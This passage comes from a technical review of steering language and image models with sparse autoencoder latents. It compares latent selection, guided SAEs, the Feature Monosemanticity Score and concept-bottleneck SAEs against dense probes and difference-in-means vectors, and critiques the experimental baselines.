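The selected latents roughly match or exceed difference in means, which scored between 0.16 and 0.32 in AxBench, depending on the layer. But AxBench tested that method on every concept, including the difficult ones. A direct comparison would test difference in means on only the concepts that pass the filter, some of which may be easy to steer by any method.

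Even so, filtering the latents addresses part of AxBench's criticism. Many latents hardly affect the output, and an average over all of them hides a minority that work reasonably well. A user can find that minority with little effort before relying on it.

### Do clearer latents steer better?

People often choose latents for steering because their descriptions are clear, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether clearer descriptions predict better steering. They measured clarity by having a language model describe each latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. They compared the average accuracy of these predictions with the average steering score across the 90 SAEs.

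The rank correlation between the clarity of an SAE's latents and how well it steered was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of SAE pairs, the SAE with clearer latents was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. With 15 SAEs at each level, only the correlation for the sparsest group was statistically significant.

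These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the clearest latents within one SAE steer better than its obscure ones, which a user choosing among latents needs to know.

According to the abstract, the correlation vanishes among latents selected for their effect on the output. But the reported correlation of −0.07 is between clarity and the percentage improvement from selection, so it shows that clarity doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from it. An SAE that already steers fairly well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the selected latents' actual scores could still be higher in clearer SAEs.

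### One decoder direction, many effects

A latent always pushes the activation in the same direction, but the formula with $J_c$ allows its effect on the output to vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each.

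They took a text on which a latent fires, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and recorded the model's raw scores for every possible next token. They then removed that latent from the reconstruction, recorded the scores again, and took the difference as the latent's effect in that text. They repeated this for up to 64 texts per latent and excluded latents with fewer than eight usable texts.

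If a latent has one stable effect, the differences from all its texts should point the same way. Hoang and colleagues therefore rescaled each difference to length 1, giving $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and calculated the average similarity between pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j$$

A value near 1 means the latent's effect is nearly the same everywhere except in strength. When the value was low, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that point in opposite directions along one line or vary within a space of a few dimensions.

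They used latents involved in the model's knowledge of which country a city is in. They found these latents by training a mask to select the ones for swapping one city's country with another's, much as Chaudhary and Geiger did in GPT-2 small. The mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU autoencoder, about a fifth of the total, compared with 2,828 in the TopK autoencoder and 3,654 in the Matryoshka one. The mask had to work for many cities and countries, so a swap between two particular cities might need far fewer latents.

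| SAE | Latents with enough texts | One stable direction | Pattern with few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the other latents had effects that were spread over many dimensions or fitted none of the patterns. Hoang and colleagues suggest that even the effects of a latent for France might vary with the kind of word needed next. Removing the latent could make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and raise the scores of words related to Spanish in another.

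Some latents support an operation instead of a fact. In one task, the prompt gave examples of words translated from one language into another, and the model had to translate a new word. The researchers found 57 latents across the three SAEs that were active on nearly all these prompts, and none had a stable direction or a pattern with few dimensions. This makes sense because a latent that helps to translate both "apple" and "chair" must promote a different word each time, and a fixed push towards one word would ruin the translation of the other.

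These results are evidence against a latent having the same effect in every text, but they don't rule out steering with one latent. Suppose each effect has a part that all texts share and an equally large part that is specific to the text. The average similarity would then be 0.5, yet amplifying the latent would still push every text partly the same way. The test also includes the scores of all possible tokens, while a person who steers towards France cares mostly about a few words related to France. Finally, Hoang and colleagues removed latents at their natural values, whereas Golden Gate Claude's latent was far above its usual range, where the later layers may respond quite differently.

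### Hundreds of latents and still one direction

If one latent doesn't work, a researcher can add several at once:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i d_i = h + v$$

With fixed strengths, the sum on the left is one dense vector, $v$, so steering with 100 latents still moves the activation along one direction. If a method needs 100 latents, that shows how poorly individual decoder directions match the best direction for control, not that controlling the concept takes 100 dimensions.

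Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied how the number of latents affects steering. One of their tasks was to change the sentiment of a model's text. They ranked latents by the difference in their behavior on positive and negative examples and added up the highest-ranked ones. As the number of latents increased from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell with every ranking method. They did not test sets smaller than 100, so the effect of steering with one or ten latents remains unknown from this study.

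A high rank was also only a rough guide to a latent's usefulness. The researchers kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with latents chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixed sets worked better than the original top 100.

They attribute part of the problem to feature splitting. If the SAE splits positive sentiment among several latents, one may rank high because it fires often, while others rank low but would steer equally well. Their method goes down the ranking and, for each latent it takes, adds the latents with the most similar directions from a larger pool, until it has the intended number. Because the total is fixed, the added latents replace some that ranked higher. Less similar latents are added with less strength.

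The table gives success rates, in percent, for sentiment. The four SAE methods rank latents by their average values, by how often they fire, by both, or by how much information they give about the model's behaviour.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | With neighbours | Gemma-2-2B | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | | 38.5 | |
| Difference in means, dense | 45.0 | | 42.5 | |
| Dense probe | 47.6 | | 44.8 | |
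| Latents, average value | 59.7 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Latents, frequency (SAIF) | 47.4 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Latents, both (STA) | 45.1 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Latents, information (SpARE) | 65.6 | 66.9 | 44.4 | 46.4 |

Adding neighbours helped in all eight cases, but by at most three percentage points. The choice of ranking mattered more in Llama, where the best method was about 20 points ahead of the worst. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, neighbours raised sentiment success by one to three points for three methods and made almost no difference for the fourth.

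Latents with similar directions don't always represent similar concepts. In examples from a task to make text less toxic, a latent for strong frustration had neighbours that were also for strong negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. A latent for differing views in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. Some gains may therefore not come from reuniting the pieces of a split concept. The descriptions of the latents may also be wrong.

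SAIF, a 2025 method by Zirui He and colleagues for making models follow instructions, also builds its steering vector from multiple latents. An instruction such as "answer in French" affects many later words, so a latent for a single pattern in the text might not be enough.

### Latents as a filter for a dense vector

In Llama-2-7B, all four sets of latents beat the dense difference in means on sentiment, one of them only barely. In AxBench, the dense vector beat single latents. The two findings are compatible. Multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the difference in its average value between the classes and adding the results gives the dense difference in means, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. Using only some of the latents omits parts of the dense vector, which helps if those parts mostly reflect accidental differences between the two sets of examples. A single latent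 omits much more, including useful parts.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use latents as this kind of filter without discarding the dense vector. They rank latents by the difference between their class averages divided by the variation within the classes. They then multiply the values of the top $k$ by a factor $m$, rebuild the activations with the reconstruction error added back, and compute a dense vector as usual. For the difference in means, this changes the original vector $v$ to

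$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{i \in \text{top } k}\Delta_i d_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in latent $i$'s average value between the classes. With $m$ between 10 and 100, the selected latents can easily dominate the result, but the original vector remains as a supplement.

The Llama-3.1-8B experiments tested values of $k$ from 50 to 50,000 in an SAE with 131,072 latents. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the share of outputs with the desired property.

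| Concept | Dense probe | Dense probe, filtered | Difference in means | Difference in means, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The filter helped every time, including on the three other concepts that Zhao and colleagues tested. However, each result comes from 50 prompts, so an improvement of four points is only two more successes. The researchers could also choose among 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ for the filtered vectors, but had no such choice for the ordinary ones. If they chose the best combination on the same prompts, luck could account for the smaller gains, though it is a less likely explanation for the 16-point gain on political speech.

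The best $k$ followed no clear pattern. Zhao and colleagues also amplified the latents outside the top $k$, which should add noise if the ranking is right. Success usually fell but sometimes stayed about the same. Some useful latents had probably ranked too low to be selected, as Liu and colleagues also found.

### Removing a concept instead of adding it

Steering can also mean removing a concept. One could delete more and more latents and plot the effect, as a causal counterpart to the probe curves. But the deletion curve and the probe curve can look very different for the same concept.

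The number of latents needed to detect a concept is a poor guide to the number one must remove to disrupt it. Suppose three latents each fire on every text about Italy and on no others. A k = 1 probe is then perfect, but a classifier may keep working until all three latents are deleted, because each carries the same information. If a concept instead requires five conditions, each with its own latent, detection needs all five, but deleting one may be enough to disrupt the concept.

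*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) explains two removal tests in SAEBench. The first starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. Researchers find the latents tied to gender, set a few of them to zero, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. In the second test, researchers train a separate probe for each of several classes, delete the latents most important for one class, and measure whether that class's probe loses accuracy while the others keep theirs.

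Both tests measure what a classifier can read from the activations, without having the model generate any text. A good result would show that a concept's latents are separate from those of other concepts, but the model might never have used the concept's latents. These are also the two measures that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rejects, so small differences in their scores mean little.

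Hoang and colleagues measured how removing latents affected the model's own answers. Using prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, they simultaneously deleted the latents that were active on nearly all prompts for a task. For comparison, they deleted equally large sets of other latents that were active about as often and as strongly. One task was the translation task described above. In the other, the model had to learn arbitrary labels for words from the prompt.

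| Task | SAE | Latents deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after deleting comparison latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Translation | Matryoshka | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |
| Word labels | ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Word labels | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Word labels | Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

Deleting nine latents made the model fail on most of the word-label prompts. Translation was more robust, perhaps because the model also learned the words in training and doesn't depend only on the prompt. In both tasks, the ReLU autoencoder's sets had the smallest effect even though they contained the most latents. The number of latents one must delete to disrupt a behaviour therefore depends on the SAE as well as the language model. The experiment deleted each set as a whole, so one or two of the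 latents may have caused most of the damage.

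## Training an autoencoder to hold a concept in one latent

An ordinary SAE trains without labels, so nothing encourages it to keep a concept such as toxicity in one latent. Researchers can instead add labels to the training and choose in advance which latent will hold the concept. Several groups have done this with some success, but a latent trained on labels may be little more than a dense probe inside an SAE.

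### A latent reserved for toxicity

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, trained an SAE on activations from Llama-3-8B and reserved one latent for toxicity. The language model itself stayed the same. To the usual reconstruction loss they added

$$L_c = -\big[\,y\log\sigma(h_0) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(h_0))\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text, and $h_0$ is the reserved latent's value before the activation function. This loss is small only if the value is high on toxic text and low on everything else. The other latents get no labels and learn whatever helps reconstruction.

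To test detection, the researchers trained decision trees, which classify text through a series of checks such as whether latent 12 is above 0.4. With the reserved latent available, a tree needed up to 98% fewer checks than with an SAE trained without the extra loss. To test steering, they rescaled the latent while the model generated text. This cut toxicity by about 15% on average and by up to 30%, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The same intervention on the SAE trained without labels produced broken text.

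That SAE was the only trained baseline. The experiment therefore shows that labels improve an SAE, but it doesn't show that someone who already has labels needs an SAE.

### Scoring how completely one latent holds a concept

A latent can detect toxicity well while many other latents detect it too. In a follow-up, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which takes both facts into account. It uses three kinds of accuracy, all from decision trees, with 0.5 for guessing:

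- $a_0$ is the accuracy of the best single latent.
- $a_p$ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after removing the top $p$.
- $c_i$ is the accuracy of a tree that has grown to step $i$ and can combine several latents.

The local score measures the drop in accuracy after removal, and the global score measures how little the extra latents add:

$$\text{local}@p = 2\,(a_0 - a_p), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

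$$\text{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local}@p + \text{global}}{2}$$

If one latent detects the concept perfectly and no other latent carries any information about it, all three quantities are 1 and so is the FMS.

Härle and colleagues give an example from a public SAE for Llama-3-8B. Its best latent has an accuracy of 0.75 and the next best reaches 0.70, so the local score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Adding latents raises accuracy by 0.21 on average, so the global score is 0.79. The FMS is therefore 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or about 0.33. The paper gives 0.34, apparently because the researchers computed the score for each of three datasets and then averaged the scores, whereas the accuracy figures used here were already averages.

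An SAE whose latents contain no information about the concept still gets an FMS of 0.25. Its best latent scores 0.5, and removing that latent changes nothing, so the local score is 0. Adding latents doesn't help either, so the global score is 1. An FMS of 0.26 is therefore barely above what an SAE gets with no information about the concept. Härle and colleagues also tried a harmonic mean of the local and global scores, which gives 0 in this case, but they preferred the ordinary mean because it is less sensitive to noise.

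### Toxicity, Shakespeare and private details

The follow-up also extends the training method to several concepts at once, under the name guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE). Härle and colleagues trained G-SAEs on toxic comments, Shakespeare lines paired with modern versions, and texts labeled for 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers. They trained ordinary SAEs on the same texts without the labels. The table also includes the public SAE from the example. The accuracies of the next best latents are calculated from the local scores.

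| Concept | SAE | Best latent, accuracy | Next best after removing it | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Public | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Public | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Personal information | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
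| Personal information | Public | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Personal information | Guided | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

For all 26 concepts, the most informative latent in the guided SAE was the one the researchers had assigned to that concept. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match that one latent, and more than 750 for usernames, phone numbers and IP addresses. The rank correlations that Härle and colleagues report convert directly into an average AUC of about 0.80 for the guided latents and about 0.59 for the ordinary ones.

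However, the ordinary SAE was a weak baseline. It allowed 2,048 active latents for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, which is hardly sparse, and it was trained only on the small labelled datasets. The public SAE, trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, beat the guided SAE on toxicity but did far worse on personal information. Labels seem to matter most for concepts that ordinary training does little to separate, such as different kinds of identifier.

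Toxicity also gained the least from guidance. Härle and colleagues suspect that it combines several things, such as hate speech and profanity. Consistent with this, one of the runner-up latents responded only to swear words. Labels don't remove this union problem, because a single boundary on one latent still has to cover all the parts.

The guided method also works on an SAE that has already been trained. A few million tokens of further training raised the public SAE's FMS from 0.42 to 0.49 on toxicity, from 0.37 to 0.46 on style and from 0.24 to 0.33 on personal information. Härle and colleagues say its general performance stayed comparable. That is fair for toxicity and style, but for personal information, a measure of how well the language model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction fell from 0.991 to 0.897.

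### What a guided latent learns

The accuracies of the next best latents matter more than the FMS. Without the guided latent, the next best latent has an accuracy of 0.71 or 0.72, about the same as the best latent in the ordinary SAE. Guidance added one good latent, but the other latents still detect the concept about as well as before.

Before the activation function, the reserved latent has the value $h_0 = w\cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the model's activation. Substituting this into $L_c$ gives exactly the loss of a logistic regression on all the coordinates of $x$. The encoder direction of a guided latent is therefore a dense probe, apart from the TopK step and some influence from the reconstruction loss.

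The decoder direction $d$ has a familiar counterpart too. Suppose the latent has learned its task perfectly, so its value equals the label $y$, and let $r$ be what the other latents contribute to the reconstruction. The $d$ that minimises the average of $\lVert x - b' - r - y\,d\rVert^2$, where $b'$ is the decoder's offset, is

$$d = (\bar x_{+} - \bar x_{-}) - (\bar r_{+} - \bar r_{-})$$

with bars for averages over positive and negative examples. This is the difference in means, minus the part that the other latents already supply. A guided latent therefore reads roughly like a dense probe and writes roughly like a difference-in-means vector. That is a sensible combination, since dense probes detect well but steer badly, but neither half requires an SAE.

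We estimate that appending a dense probe's output to the ordinary SAE as one more latent could nearly double the FMS without changing any existing latent. The ordinary SAE's best latent has an average accuracy of 0.70. If the probe had an accuracy of 0.86 and a global score of 0.90, the averages for the guided latents, the local score would be 2 × (0.86 − 0.70) = 0.32. The FMS would then be 0.86 × (0.32 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.52, which is also the guided SAEs' actual average. The paper does not include this experiment, and the probe's accuracy is an assumption.

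Guidance also made almost no difference for concepts without labels. On SAEBench's k = 1 probing tasks, the guided and ordinary SAEs differed by at most 0.012 in accuracy, and the guided SAE was less accurate on one of the three datasets.

### Steering with a guided latent

Härle and colleagues steer by scaling the guided latent's decoder direction to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's norm and adding it to the stream. The success rate in the table averages two scores, one for the presence or absence of the concept and one for text quality. DiffVec is a dense vector computed from differences between activations on contrasting examples.

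| Method | Less toxic | More Shakespearean | Both at once | Less personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided latent never scores worse, but it beats the dense vector by only 0.01 on toxicity and ties with it on two concepts at once. The guided SAE had a clearer lead when a language model compared the outputs directly. Härle and colleagues attribute the good result on toxicity to an adjustment that steers harder when more of the concept is present. But according to their method section, this adjustment is always 1 when there is only one concept, so it can't explain that result.

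Text quality held up well in the smaller models. In Llama-3-8B, steering cut toxicity by 91% and lowered the grammar and spelling score by about 1%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it cut toxicity by 86% but lowered the grammar and spelling score by 12%. Steered outputs can also be fluent but slightly absurd. When one prompt ended mid-insult at the word "stupid", the steered model continued with "visitor". The text was no longer toxic, but it was unclear how the word fit the argument being described.

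### Interpretable units and steerable units in vision models

For images, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) first measured how often the latents of an ordinary SAE are both interpretable and steerable. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's image encoder. An automatic tool gave each latent the label that best matched the images on which it fired, and the interpretability score was how closely the label matched.

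For steerability, they showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's encoder. They set one latent to a high value and asked for a one-word description of the image. The score was the similarity between the answer and the latent's label. A latent labelled "bread" scores well if LLaVA reports seeing bread in the blank image. Kulkarni and colleagues then divided the latents at the average of each score:

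| | Steers worse than average | Steers better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to interpret than average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Easier to interpret than average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

A quarter of the latents steer well but are hard to interpret, and only 18.8% do well on both measures. Of the easily interpreted latents, 49% steer better than average, compared with 41% of the others, so interpretability is a weak predictor of steerability. The split was almost the same in a second vision model. These standards are relative, and average steerability was only about 0.2 on a scale to 1, so many latents that steer better than average may still steer poorly.

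The SAE also lacked latents for many concepts. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts but only 55% to 73% of two longer lists related to its own training images. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because each latent gets only one label. If a list contains both "sofa" and "couch", one may count as missing because the other matched the latent slightly better.

### Pruning accounts for most of the improvement

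Kulkarni and colleagues then built a concept-bottleneck SAE. They deleted the latents with the lowest combined scores, kept 30,000, and added a new latent for each concept on a user's list that the remaining latents didn't cover. A smaller CLIP model estimated how strongly each concept was present in an image, so no person labelled any images. They trained the encoder directions of the new latents to match these estimates, and trained the decoder directions so that the new encoder could detect the right concepts in the SAE's reconstruction of an activation.

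| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability, other latents at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Original SAE, deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Original SAE, kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New, supervised | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Final SAE, all | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The final SAE is much better than the original on every measure, but nearly all of the gain in this table comes from deleting poor latents. The new latents slightly reduce steerability. Across all the models tested, the paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability.

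Comparing the new latents with the original SAE as a whole is a better way to judge supervision. The new latents are twice as interpretable and steer modestly better. They steer less well than the latents that survived pruning, but those survived partly because of their steerability scores. The interpretability comparison is also biased, because the training targets came from one CLIP model and the scores from a larger one, so some of the advantage may reflect agreement between two similar models.

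Supervision therefore improves detection more than steering here, as it did for the ordinary latents that Wu and colleagues chose by AUC. The extra training step for steering contributed only 2.9%.

### Guided latents in image generators

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test of control in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They tried to stop an image generator from drawing particular objects, such as horses, by steering against the latents for those objects. They adapted the guided SAE to this task and also tested SAEmnesia, their earlier method that uses labels to tie an object to one latent.

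The latents located objects very precisely in the image as it was generated, but steering with them often damaged the image. A vision-language model flagged flaws, such as grey blobs, in 43.1% of the images from the guided SAE and 49.8% of those from SAEmnesia, compared with 2% without any intervention. An SAE trained without labels did only somewhat worse, at 57%. These rates may be too low, since in a smaller sample of SAEmnesia's images, people saw flaws in 90.7% and the model flagged only 39.5%.

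Cassano and colleagues then used the same latents only as detectors. Wherever a latent detected part of a horse, they replaced the generator's vector for that patch with one from elsewhere in the same image. Flaws fell to 22.5% for the guided SAE, and its success rate at removing objects rose from 78% to 94%. The latents had detected the right patches, so the damage came from steering along their decoder directions. With the guided SAE, 99.5% of the steered vectors had lengths outside the generator's normal range. Weaker steering might do less damage, but in the researchers' examples it failed to erase the object.

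### The cost in labels

Finding the right latent in an ordinary SAE also requires labelled examples, so Härle and colleagues argue that guidance only moves the need for labels to an earlier stage. They acknowledge that adding a concept later means labelling more text and training again, which quickly becomes impractical for a long list of concepts.

A dense probe or a difference in means takes less compute than an autoencoder because neither requires training thousands of other latents. Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples per concept for these methods. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), logistic regression on 400 examples ranked the held-out texts perfectly in 67% of cases. The difference in means did so in only 17%, but its average AUC was about 97% of logistic regression's.

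The papers on guided latents only partly made this comparison. Neither of the two by Härle and colleagues reports a dense probe trained on the same labels, so we can't tell whether a guided latent detects a concept better than this simplest alternative. The second paper compared steering with dense vectors, but it computed DiffVec from 20 to 192 examples and trained the guided SAE on whole datasets. The guided latent's largest lead, 0.11 on personal information, might shrink if both methods had the same labels. Kulkarni and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary SAE.

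Training may not require a label for every example. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, placed a concept such as "red" in a chosen part of a network's latent space using labels for fewer than 0.1% of the examples. They could then suppress the concept temporarily or delete it permanently. However, their method shapes the representation during training and doesn't explain an already trained model.

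### Whose dimension is it?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive control in *AlignSAE*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about invented people, such as where someone was born or studied, and trained an SAE with one reserved latent for each of six relations. They tied each reserved latent to its relation, penalised correlations between the reserved latents and the rest, and required the reserved latents to be sufficient for predicting the answer. Swapping one relation for another through these latents succeeded 94.8% of the time.

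The result is evidence that the model's activations contain the relation in a form a linear readout can find, but Yang and colleagues attribute the one-to-one match between relations and latents to the training objective, not necessarily to the model. Likewise, a guided latent for toxicity or Shakespeare shows that some direction separates the labelled texts, which a dense probe would also show. It can't show that the language model keeps the concept on one axis, because the researchers put it there, and we can learn even less from it about what an SAE would have found without labels.

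A more informative experiment would fit a dense probe, a difference in means and a guided latent to the same examples, using several training set sizes. It would then subtract the guided latent's contribution from the activation and train a new dense probe on the remainder. The FMS doesn't replace this last step, because its removal test deletes a latent from the list without changing the model's activation.
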